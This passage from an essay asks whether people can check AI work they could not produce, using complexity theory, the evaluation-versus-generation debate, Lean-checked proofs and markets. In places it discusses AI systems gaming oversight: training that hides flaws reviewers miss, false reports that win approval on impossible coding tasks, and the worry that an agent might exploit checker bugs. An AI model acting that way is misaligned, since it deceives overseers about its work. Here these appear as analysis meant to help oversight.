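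There are cleverer ways to search, and sometimes a short argument can prove that a tour is the shortest. If the ten cities lie in a ring, each 10 km from its two neighbours and further from all the others, the tour around the ring is 100 km long. Any tour must use two roads at every city, and the two shortest roads at each city add up to 20 km. The total for ten cities is 200 km, but this counts every road twice, so no tour can be shorter than 100 km. For cities scattered irregularly, though, this bound is usually less than the length of the best tour, so it can't prove that the tour is the shortest. Nobody knows a kind of short proof that would work for every map, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one.

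Problems in NP are guaranteed to have short certificates only for "yes" answers, though some have them for "no" answers too. For instance, the full list of a number's prime factors can confirm either that it has a prime factor below 50 or that it has none. But "no tour is shorter" is a claim about every tour, so no single example can confirm it.

*Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* finds the same difficulty in everyday tasks such as planning errands, seating wedding guests and timetabling exams. People usually put in some effort and settle for a good enough result. An overseer can often accept a good enough plan from an AI system too. If she sets a standard in advance, such as a budget or a maximum delivery time, she can check that the plan meets it without knowing whether a better plan exists.

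Claims about safety are harder to check, because many of them cover every case. A single input that makes a program leak passwords proves that the program is unsafe, but a program can pass a million tests and still leak passwords on an input nobody tried. A programmer can sometimes supply a formal proof that covers every input. In an interactive proof, a weak checker can also confirm some claims about every case by questioning a more powerful prover.

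### The dispute over evaluation and generation

Some AI safety researchers think the gap between solving and checking extends well beyond mathematics. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022), Leike wrote that evaluation is easier than generation, called this "a very general principle that holds across many domains", and said it was true of alignment research too. He later gave the example of a large body of code written by a language model. People are bad at finding subtle bugs in code, but Leike argued that if a second model points to a possible bug, a person can judge whether it is real much more easily than she could have found it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei writes that a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but anyone can quickly tell whether it works.

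The alignment researcher John Wentworth disputed the principle in 2022. He argued that people get the intuition from P and NP, but NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample was the task of writing a program that halts. This is easy to do, since the program can just print "hello" and stop, but checking a proposed solution can be impossible because no general method can determine whether any given program halts.

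Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who had described tasks "beyond human scale" in 2018, replied that most people's intuition comes instead from everyday life, where, for example, reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one. He thought Wentworth's example depended on borderline cases. It is easy to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall and very hard to tell whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies, but someone who wants a tall pile can ask for a taller one. Likewise, suppose someone asks for a program that halts and receives one that halts only if it finds a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic. She can say "try again" without working out whether a contradiction exists.

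This is a good answer if the supplier is honest. But a defender of Wentworth could reply that the trouble comes more from adversaries than from borderline cases. A supplier who wants to get something harmful past the overseer will look for a program that seems clear but isn't, and her check has to work on anything he might send. Leike named encryption as an exception to his principle, and it fits this worry because anyone with the key can produce an encrypted message, but a reviewer without the key can't read it.

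In Wei's example, someone who hires a contractor to write part of an app can run it and see whether the buttons work. Finding out whether the code has security holes is much harder. Formal verification tools can prove that code meets a specification, but critics of Leike's principle object that specifying exactly what the code should do can take as much work as writing it. They add that a programmer can stick to techniques she understands well, while a reviewer has to deal with whatever technique the programmer chose. Leike called it an open question how much easier evaluation is than generation without feedback from the real world, for instance when a reviewer isn't allowed to run the code. That restriction would make sense if the code might be malicious.

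Wentworth later extended his argument to ordinary goods such as refrigerators and keyboards, which may have flaws that buyers never notice. Defenders of the principle replied that this shows only that evaluation isn't *easy*. To show that it isn't *easier*, he would have to argue that buyers could more easily build a better refrigerator than notice what is wrong with theirs. They are right about what the principle claims, but an overseer needs a check that is accurate and quick enough for the decision she has to make. If finding a solution takes a thousand years and checking it takes a hundred, checking is ten times easier but still too slow to be useful to her.

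Christiano's "try again" shows how an overseer might get an answer she can check. If she can insist on answers in a checkable form, such as a program with a proof that it halts, she can reject everything else, including many good answers. She gives up some of what the system could do, and how much depends on the task.

### Bounded checks and full competence

Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, draws a useful line between checks that a student can make without being able to do the work and checks that take nearly the same competence as the work itself. An eigenvector of a matrix $A$ is a nonzero vector $v$ that $A$ only stretches or shrinks, or reverses, so that $Av = \lambda v$ for some number $\lambda$. A student who has no idea how to find one can still check a proposed one by multiplying:

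$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = 3\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Osano calls checks like this bounded. But the student can't use such a substitution to decide whether a growing population should be modeled with an exponential curve or one that levels off. To judge that, she has to know about as much as the person who chose the model, and sometimes more, because "a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid". Osano puts judging whether a proof step is valid in the same group, and cites research in which undergraduates judged supposed proofs by their format and use of symbols instead of their logic.

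Osano's examples of bounded checks also include a much weaker kind, testing that a probability lies between 0 and 1. A probability of 1.3 must be wrong, but one of 0.3 may be wrong too, so this test can reject an answer but never confirm one, while the eigenvector check can do both. An overseer who has only the weaker kind of check can catch careless mistakes but still miss a wrong answer that looks competent.

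Osano also claims that the tasks for which AI is most useful, including research-level argument, are exactly the ones without a bounded check. The mathematics of 2026 contradicts this, because a proof checker can check the validity of each step with a bounded procedure, at least once someone has written the proof in the checker's language. Choosing a model for the population still has no bounded check, as Osano says.

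### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Researchers call a task crisp if it has clear success criteria that experts agree on, and fuzzy if it lacks them, in which case reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Factoring a number and finding the shortest tour are crisp tasks, while designing a good school curriculum and much safety research are fuzzy. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* responds to Leike's optimism with the objection that alignment research is currently difficult to evaluate.

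A solution can be hard to check even when the criterion for success is precise. Everyone agrees what makes a tour of a set of cities the shortest, but there may be no practical way to confirm that a given tour is. Human judgement can still be useful when the criterion is vague. Ten teachers may rank two curricula differently and all notice that a third leaves out fractions.

Crisp and fuzzy tasks can both be hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement of the output is systematically wrong. Whether a robot hand is holding an object is a crisp question, but the camera angle misled OpenAI's raters. The researchers could discover the mistake because they could compare the ratings with whether the hand was actually holding the object. A fuzzy task may have no agreed answer, so a bias shared by the raters can look just like expert agreement. This makes tasks that are both fuzzy and hard to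 supervise especially dangerous.

### How selection for approval makes checking harder

So far the reviewer's accuracy has been a fixed property of the reviewer and the task. It can also fall because of what training does to the outputs. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them flawed, and a reviewer catches 90% of the flaws and never rejects good work. She accepts the 900 good outputs and 10 flawed ones, so 10 of the 910 outputs she accepts are flawed, or 1.1%. In general, if a share $f$ of outputs is flawed and she catches a share $c$ of the flaws, the flawed share of what she accepts is

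$$\frac{f(1-c)}{1-fc}.$$

Now suppose developers train the system on her approval until only the kinds of flaws she misses remain, and 100 of 1,000 outputs are still flawed. Her $c$ has dropped from 0.9 to 0, although she is as careful as before. She accepts all 1,000 outputs, 10% of which are flawed. Her acceptance rate has risen from 91% to 100%, so the system seems perfect to anyone who looks only at approval.

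The example assumes that training replaces the flaws she catches with flaws she misses. If training instead fixed the 90 flaws she used to catch and changed nothing else, only 10 outputs in 1,000 would be flawed, or 1%, slightly better than before. She approves an output whether its flaw has been fixed or hidden, so the result depends largely on which the system learns more easily. A spelling mistake is easier to correct than to hide, but on the impossible coding tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe, the system can win approval only by giving a false report.

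The discussion under *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment* applies this to plans for having AI do alignment research. One commenter argues that selecting for strategies that look promising to a human reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer, and that evaluation is then no longer easier than generation. According to a reply, it is very unclear how big this problem is for alignment research. The same pressure weakens Christiano's "try again" if the system learns from rejections, because it also learns what the reviewer can detect. Asking again does no harm if the system produces each new attempt independently.

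An exact check holds up much better under the pressure of training, because no wrong answer passes it, however long training lasts. If a system must supply two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 1,927, only 41 and 47 will pass. But if the person who wrote the check left out "greater than 1", 1 × 1,927 also passes, and training is likely to settle on that answer because finding it requires no factoring.

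## Scientific complexity: results that can be checked but not understood

Few scientific results can be checked by something as simple as multiplying two numbers. Scientists usually judge new work by understanding it, and this was getting harder long before AI systems did any research. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argued that each generation has more to learn than the last before it can discover anything new. Researchers can study for longer, or they can learn a narrower field and rely on colleagues for the rest. Jones found signs of both in American patent records. Over time, inventors were older at their first patent, changed fields less often, and worked in larger teams.

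Good teaching makes difficult results easier to learn. Students now learn in a year of calculus what took the best mathematicians of the seventeenth century decades to work out, because later mathematicians found better notation and shorter arguments. But finding these simplifications takes time, and the work usually starts only after somebody has understood the result.

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't then know everything about the process that bears on whether to believe its result. He calls it essentially opaque if her nature makes that knowledge impossible. A payroll program is opaque to an accountant who can't read code, but she could learn. A climate model that does trillions of calculations is essentially opaque to everyone, because nobody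 lives long enough to follow them all.

Scientists have good reasons to trust some opaque processes, even though they cannot follow every step. They can run a climate model on past decades and compare the output with recorded temperatures, or run it on a simple case they can solve by hand. In mathematics, one way of checking results without following every step has become so exact that people can be nearly certain of a result none of them understands.

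### Proofs too long to read

A proof is surveyable if it is short and clear enough for a person to read and take in. The idea comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. As Enayat (2026) explains in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, Wittgenstein cared less about length than about whether people could recognise and reproduce a proof.

Surveyability became a practical problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. They showed that the smallest map needing five colours, if one existed, would contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then checked each arrangement and found that if a map containing it needed five colours, so did a smaller map. So no map needing five colours could be the smallest, which means none exists. *The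 Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes Haken's 1978 remark that the computer could print the whole proof, perhaps on 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?"

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether an argument that no mathematician had checked in full was still a proof. He thought mathematicians believed the four-color theorem partly because they believed the computer had worked properly. One reply is that readers of ordinary proofs also depend on something fallible. A mathematician on page 400 relies on her memory of having checked page 3, and she may have missed an error there. Tymoczko was right that the computer introduced a new thing to trust, but it wasn't obviously less trustworthy than the human checking it replaced.

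The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that combined a long written argument with extensive computation. Twelve referees worked on it for about four years, then reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't certify all of it and had no energy left to continue. In response, Hales started a project to write out every step for a proof checker. The project finished in 2014 and took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

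Formal checking used to lag far behind research. *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* notes that the four-colour theorem was not formally verified until 2005, 29 years after it was proved. AI systems have since made formalization much faster. Hales reports that in 2026 an Anthropic project wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In these cases, people already understood the theorem, or at least the strategy of the proof. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* argues that the turning point comes when nobody has that understanding, regardless of how much of the work machines did before then.

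### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeta function,

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

This sum converges when the real part of $s$ is greater than 1, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that, if the conjecture is true, it gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from its expected value.

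On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. It also proved the same claim for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. He released no paper, only 17 million lines of code for Lean, a programming language and proof checker. A person who read one line every five seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take about 12 years to finish. A version in ordinary prose wouldn't have helped much, since Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives its length as 60,000 pages. Alpöge's announcement had said more than 250,000 pages, but he later said that the number was a joke. Taiwan's 自由時報, in *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026), reports that he had expected mathematicians to see the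 humour.

Nobody had to read the proof to check it. *Lean* (Subramanian, 2026) describes the program's design as a small trusted kernel that checks proofs from untrusted sources. The kernel tests each step against fixed rules of logic, regardless of whether a mathematician, an AI system or a random number generator proposed it. The test requires no understanding of what a prime number is.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the first day's results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He reported that all 175,187 files compiled in Lean without errors. He also listed the axioms the proof used, to rule out a "proof" that simply assumed the hypothesis, and found only Lean's three standard axioms.

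Sutherland then exported the proof as a data file of about 62 gigabytes, so that other checkers could test it without running Alpöge's code. One, nanoda, accepted the whole file in 28 minutes on a large machine. Another, con-leche, accepted all 1,468,418 definitions, theorems and other declarations in just over three minutes. A third, lean4lean, checked the compiled files one at a time. It stopped on five because they needed more steps than its default limit allowed, but accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of two checkers stopped without a verdict because they couldn't handle one type of definition in the proof.

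A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics, with over 100,000 definitions.) By then Lean's official kernel had also accepted the exported file, and dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export. This repetition matters because Sutherland had run his checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had found the proof, and relying on his word or Claude's would have been a serious weakness. He published the files and commands, so anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the test.

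The checkers themselves can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who wrote con-leche, recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that several were found in Lean's kernel and other checkers over a short period. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner has never seen one do so without being asked. Using several checkers helps if their bugs are unrelated. If three such checkers each had a one in a thousand chance of accepting a particular false proof, the chance that all three would accept it would be one in a billion. But all the checkers implement the same logic, so a flaw in that logic would affect every one.

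Breitner built con-leche with this in mind. It comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement, if standard set theory is consistent. Someone has to check that formal proof too, so some trust is still needed, but mathematicians already make the remaining assumptions in nearly everything they do.

A proof that people could read fared much worse. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Ravi Vakil of Stanford also posted a 940-page draft on 20 November, in which Alessandro Masullo tried to prove the generalized hypothesis without AI. One expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

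The Lean proof makes mathematicians certain that the theorem is true, but they mostly don't understand why it is. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted proofs from that day by how well people understood them, and this one came last (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). People still judged a solution that none of them fully understood, and they had very good grounds for their judgement. Premise 2, that people cannot evaluate solutions to problems beyond human cognition, therefore fails even when restricted to solutions too long and difficult for anyone to follow.

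### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Buzzard had published a guide to judging AI-written Lean code, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It sets out four questions:

1. Does the formal statement, the claim written in Lean's language, match what people meant?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

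Computers can do most of the work of answering questions 2 to 4, but powerful enough ones can be hard to get. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't vouch for anything until he saw the code compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Question 3 differs from question 2 because code can compile perfectly and still prove something else. A library of 17 million lines could, for instance, define an altered zeta function under a familiar name. For the Riemann proof, volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and relied only on Mathlib. Two independent programs compared this statement with the theorem at the end of Alpöge's library and confirmed that they matched, including all the underlying definitions.

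Question 1 needs a person. Buzzard's example is this attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c, n:\quad n \ge 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \ne c^n.$$

The statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Nobody will be able to prove it, but Lean will still compile it because it is well-formed.

That slip does no lasting harm, because the failure to find a proof would soon lead someone to notice it. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another never gives a result below 0, so 3 − 5 equals 0. No natural numbers can then satisfy the condition "if $a - b$ is less than 0", so a theorem that begins with it is trivial to prove, whatever the rest of it says. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) warns that a proof checker will certify a flawless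 proof of "a subtly different theorem". Similarly, someone who asks for two factors of 1,927 and forgets to exclude 1 can be given 1 and 1,927.

For the Riemann hypothesis the comparison was easy. Mathlib's version amounts to

$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\},\quad s \ne 1 \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A number theorist can compare this with the textbook version in a minute. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one there. The extra condition $s \ne 1$ keeps that choice from affecting the theorem. Experts had vetted the statement and the definition of $\zeta$ long before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted them to suit the proof.

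Other statements are far longer. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification in 2026. According to Buzzard, the file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. About 5,600 of those lines affect what the statement means, because they define the groups on the list. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which fit no general pattern.

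Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. If one group on the list had the wrong definition, the real group would probably be missing, the classification would be false, and no proof would exist. But this argument works only for definitions that are too narrow. If one definition covered every finite group, the theorem would be true but worthless. People therefore still need to read those 5,600 lines, which would take about eight hours at five seconds per line. Understanding them would surely take much longer.

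Mismatches between a paper and its formal proof are sometimes easy to find. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code attached. Buzzard counts about 38 cases in which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the paper, and a reader who stopped at "checked in Lean" would have wrongly concluded that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

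Two proofs of the same theorem can also fail to match. OpenAI produced both a Lean proof and a written proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the two proofs don't correspond. The theorem is still proved, but the Lean check gives no assurance about the argument that people read.

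### Whether correctness is enough

Mathematicians disagree about how valuable the Riemann proof is. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) discuss the Navier–Stokes result in *After Math*, where they distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which people can understand and use. They want both, and call a result with only a logical proof an answer rather than a solution. The distinction hardly mattered in the past, because nobody could construct an enormously complicated proof without first seeing why the theorem was true. They add that intelligible arguments without logical proofs also cause trouble, because a field can't safely build on a grand idea whose details nobody has filled in.

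In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede give a reason that bears more directly on oversight. A reader can check all of a traditional proof herself, at least in principle, but she has to rely on software to check 17 million lines of Lean. This is true, but relying on software isn't much like taking someone's word. She can choose which checker to run, write her own if she doubts the others, and repeat the test as often as she likes. In practice, a reader of a long traditional proof takes a good deal from other people's papers on trust.

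*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) says more bluntly that a verified but unreadable proof conveys one bit of information, verified or not verified, and no understanding. This is a fair description, but an overseer deciding whether an output is correct needs exactly that bit, and it can be very useful. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime and proved that it always works if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. Anyone can now rely on that guarantee without understanding any of Alpöge's proof.

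Hales is among those who put correctness first. He values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". What philosophers call the Standard View gives this position a theoretical basis. According to the logician Jeremy Avigad, one of its best-known defenders, an ordinary mathematical claim is a theorem if and only if its formal counterpart has a formal proof, so a checked proof is enough to justify believing the claim. Avigad still thinks understanding matters, and he isn't gloomy about AI. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) describes the mathematical community's response on blogs as generally positive and encouraging.

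Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, for example, was wrong but still valuable, because Appel and Haken built on its method nearly a century later. To show that correctness isn't sufficient, they cite Yehuda Rav's thought experiment about an oracle that could rule on the truth of any mathematical statement. Rav thought such a machine would be a disaster for mathematics, because people develop most of their new concepts and methods while looking for proofs.

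Tao (2026) gave a concrete version of Rav's worry in a September post on the Navier–Stokes problem, a few days before OpenAI announced its result. He wrote that fluid engineers didn't need the answer because their simulations already work well. In his view, much of the problem's value lay in the ideas people would have while trying to solve it, and an AI solution of the wrong kind could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Mathematicians can still look for a better proof, but it may be harder to find students or funding for a problem that is no longer open.

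*Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) argues that after someone has found and verified a proof, somebody must still explain it clearly, other mathematicians must digest and accept it, and its best form must eventually enter the textbooks. AI systems speed up finding and verifying proofs much more than these later steps, so Tao expects verified proofs to pile up faster than people can absorb them. He also doubts that better AI writing will solve this. When a human author struggles with a step, the text usually shows it, perhaps through an apology or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn where to slow down. AI-written proofs often explain trivial steps at length and new ones too briefly.

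These writers are largely answering different questions. Hales and Avigad are right that a checked formal proof settles whether a theorem is true. But mathematicians who want to know what to work on next, or whether the method will extend to other problems, need the understanding that De Toffoli, Duede and Tao ask for. An overseer may be in either position. A certificate is enough if she only needs to know that a piece of software meets its specification, but to decide whether that specification still makes sense for a new use, she needs to know why the software works.

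It is also too early to say that the Riemann proof is beyond human understanding. Landymore quotes Alpöge's guess that most of it will turn out to be unnecessary. There is some precedent for this. Hales mentions an AI-written formal proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions that shrank from 500,000 lines to 200,000 after pruning.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

One experiment has tested whether people can learn ideas that a machine found on its own. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's neural network for concepts that human players lacked. They treated a concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal activity, and looked for directions that separated positions where AlphaZero chose a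 certain kind of plan from positions where it didn't.

Most such directions would be useless to a person, so the researchers filtered them twice. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept only if it then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. They also discarded concepts that already seemed to appear in the games of top human players.

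Four of the world's leading grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles built around the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's moves in those puzzles, with no explanation in words, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first ones. Some of AlphaZero's moves went against the usual principles of chess, for example by giving up material for an advantage that would appear only much later.

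The study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with this type of puzzle. The researchers also scored an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. That is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero had shown its strength by winning games, but it would not help an overseer who was trying to find out whether the machine was right. And because the researchers kept only concepts that they could teach to another network, the study can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could never learn. It does show that people could learn at least a few ideas that no human had come up with.

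### Why laboratory science has no proof checker

Lean can check a proof because the file contains all the axioms, definitions and steps that the conclusion depends on. A claim about a protein or a drug depends on facts about the physical world, which Lean can't check. De Toffoli and Duede note that evidence in the empirical sciences can't bring about agreement in the way a proof does.

Suppose an AI system proposes a new drug, and in a trial none of 1,000 patients has a serious reaction. If the drug causes such a reaction in one patient out of 10,000, a trial of this size has about a 90% chance of missing it:

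$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.90.$$

If a million people then take the drug, about 100 of them will have the reaction. A larger trial would be less likely to miss the reaction, but no trial can rule it out as firmly as a proof rules out a counterexample.

A computer can repeat a statistical analysis or confirm that a prediction follows from a set of equations, but it can't tell whether someone contaminated the samples or whether the equations describe the cell. The Navier–Stokes proof has the same limit. It shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds, but real water never moves infinitely fast, so in such a case the equations would have stopped describing the water. Checking the proof in Lean doesn't show where that happens.

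Scientists can still test the predictions of a theory they don't understand, and independent work can corroborate it, as happened with Mythos 5's protein mechanism. Such tests can be very convincing, especially when nobody expected the prediction. But each test takes laboratory time, however quickly the AI system produced the idea, and covers only the conditions it was run under. A scientist who knows why a mechanism works can often guess where it will stop working, while one who has only a list of successful predictions has to find that out by experiment.

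## Large-scale coordination: judging plans that use everyone's knowledge

An overseer judging an AI system's plan for a city's food supply would know hardly any of the millions of facts the plan depends on. Nobody could send her all of them, as a laboratory can send its data to anyone who wants to check its conclusions, because many have never been written down. For example, a baker knows which of her ovens is unreliable, and a driver knows which road floods.

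### Knowledge that no one has in full

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the main economic problem any society faces is how to use knowledge that is spread among many people. Someone who knew everybody's preferences and all the available resources would only have to do a very large calculation, but no single mind ever has all those facts. A shipper, for instance, makes a living from knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. Facts like this change by the day, and official statistics lose them by lumping together things that differ in location and quality. Some of the knowledge is also tacit (a later term that Hayek didn't use), meaning people can act on it but can't put it into words. An AI system with sensors in every warehouse would know much more than any ministry, but a supplier who wanted a larger allocation could still exaggerate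 what he needed.

The number of possible deals also grows much faster than the number of people. Among $n$ people there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so ten people have 45 possible two-way deals and a thousand have 499,500. Prices remove most of this pairwise work. People bartering 1,000 kinds of goods would need an exchange rate for each of the 499,500 pairs of goods, but with money they need only 1,000 prices.

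In Hayek's example, a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin. The price rises, so a can maker uses less tin or switches to a substitute, and the makers of the substitute have to adjust too. Perhaps only a handful of people know why tin became scarce, yet tens of thousands use it more sparingly. Hayek didn't think these adjustments were ever perfect, but through them people collectively solve a problem that none of them understands.

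A market also divides the work of evaluation. The can maker decides whether tin is worth its price to her and can refuse to buy it, but nobody has to judge the market as a whole. People would lose this check if they had to follow a central plan from an AI system. The check is incomplete, since buyers and sellers have little reason to consider pollution that harms somebody else, and a person with no money has no say.

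### Prices that are hard to find and easy to check

In a Fisher market, a simple economic model, each buyer has a fixed budget. The market is in equilibrium if every buyer gets the best bundle she can afford and demand for each good equals supply. If every buyer values each unit of a given good equally, however many she already has, a computer can find the equilibrium prices quickly. The problem becomes much harder if value falls in steps, for example if a buyer values the first kilo of apples at £3 and each further kilo at £1.

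Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2026), in *Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets*, proved that this version is PPAD-complete even if demand for each good may differ from supply by some fixed margin below 1/11 (about 9%). Later work raised the margin to 1/9. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes PPAD as roughly the search problems that must have a solution for the same reason that every game has a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only her own. An example is a maze of one-way corridors where every room has at most one entrance and one exit, and a walker starts in a room with no entrance. She must eventually reach a dead end, because returning to an earlier room would require an entrance it doesn't have. But if the maze has $2^{100}$ rooms, the walk could take trillions of years even at a billion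 rooms a second, and computer scientists doubt that any shortcut works for every maze.

A computer that knew buyers' and sellers' preferences could imitate their haggling, so markets can't reliably find such prices if computers can't. Either markets sometimes fail to reach equilibrium, or real markets are easier than the worst cases in the proof. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* calls the economic relevance of these results debatable, along with that of the theorems that prove an equilibrium exists.

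Deligkas and colleagues note that a proposed equilibrium is easy to check. For each buyer, a program calculates the best she could do with her budget at the stated prices and compares that with what she gets. Then it adds up the demand for each good. An AI system that found equilibrium prices for a market of this kind would have solved a very difficult problem, and people could confirm its answer with an ordinary computer. But someone would have to supply the program with the value of each good to each buyer, and Hayek argued that nobody has that information.

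### A plan that comes with a proof

Some plans carry a certificate that no other plan is better. Suppose a workshop makes $x$ batches of tables and $y$ batches of cabinets a week, and earns £3,000 from a batch of tables and £2,000 from a batch of cabinets. Either kind of batch takes one day on the saw, which is free for four days. Tables need one tin of varnish per batch and cabinets need three, and there are six tins. Tables also need a load of oak per batch, and there are three loads. In thousands of pounds, the problem is to

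$$\text{maximise } 3x+2y \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+y\le 4,\quad x+3y\le 6,\quad x\le 3,\quad x,y\ge 0.$$

This is a linear programme, because every expression in it is a sum of fixed multiples of the unknowns. Suppose an AI system proposes three batches of tables and one of cabinets. The owner can see that this stays within all the limits and earns 11. To prove that nothing earns more, the system adds a price for each resource: 2 for a day on the saw, 0 for a tin of varnish and 1 for a load of oak. At these prices a batch of tables uses resources worth 2 + 1 = 3, which is exactly what it earns, and a batch of cabinets uses resources worth 2, which is also exactly what it earns. So no plan can earn more than the workshop's whole stock is worth, and the stock is worth 4 × 2 + 6 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 11. In symbols,

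$$3x+2y = 2(x+y)+x \le 2\cdot 4+3 = 11.$$

The claim that no plan earns more covers every possible plan, just as the claim that no delivery route is shorter covers every route, but the owner can check this one in a minute. Every linear programme that has a best plan also has prices that prove it is the best. With a million products, a reviewer would need a computer, but only to multiply and add. Hayek observed that even a single mind with all the facts would have to attach a number like these prices to every resource. The guarantee fails if the answer must be a whole number. If a table takes two days on the saw and the saw is free for three, the prices prove only that the workshop can't make more than one and a half tables, though it can finish only one.

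The proof depends on the numbers that went into it. If the supplier actually has only two loads of oak, the workshop can't carry out the plan, even though the arithmetic is correct. The proof also depends on the objective. Suppose each batch of tables costs the neighbours £2,500 in noise and dust. If the objective includes that cost, a batch of tables is worth only 0.5, and the best plan is to make two batches of cabinets and no tables. That plan is worth 4, compared with 3.5 for the original. We can use prices to prove that each plan is best for its own objective, but not to decide whether the objective should include the cost to the neighbours.

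### Wicked problems

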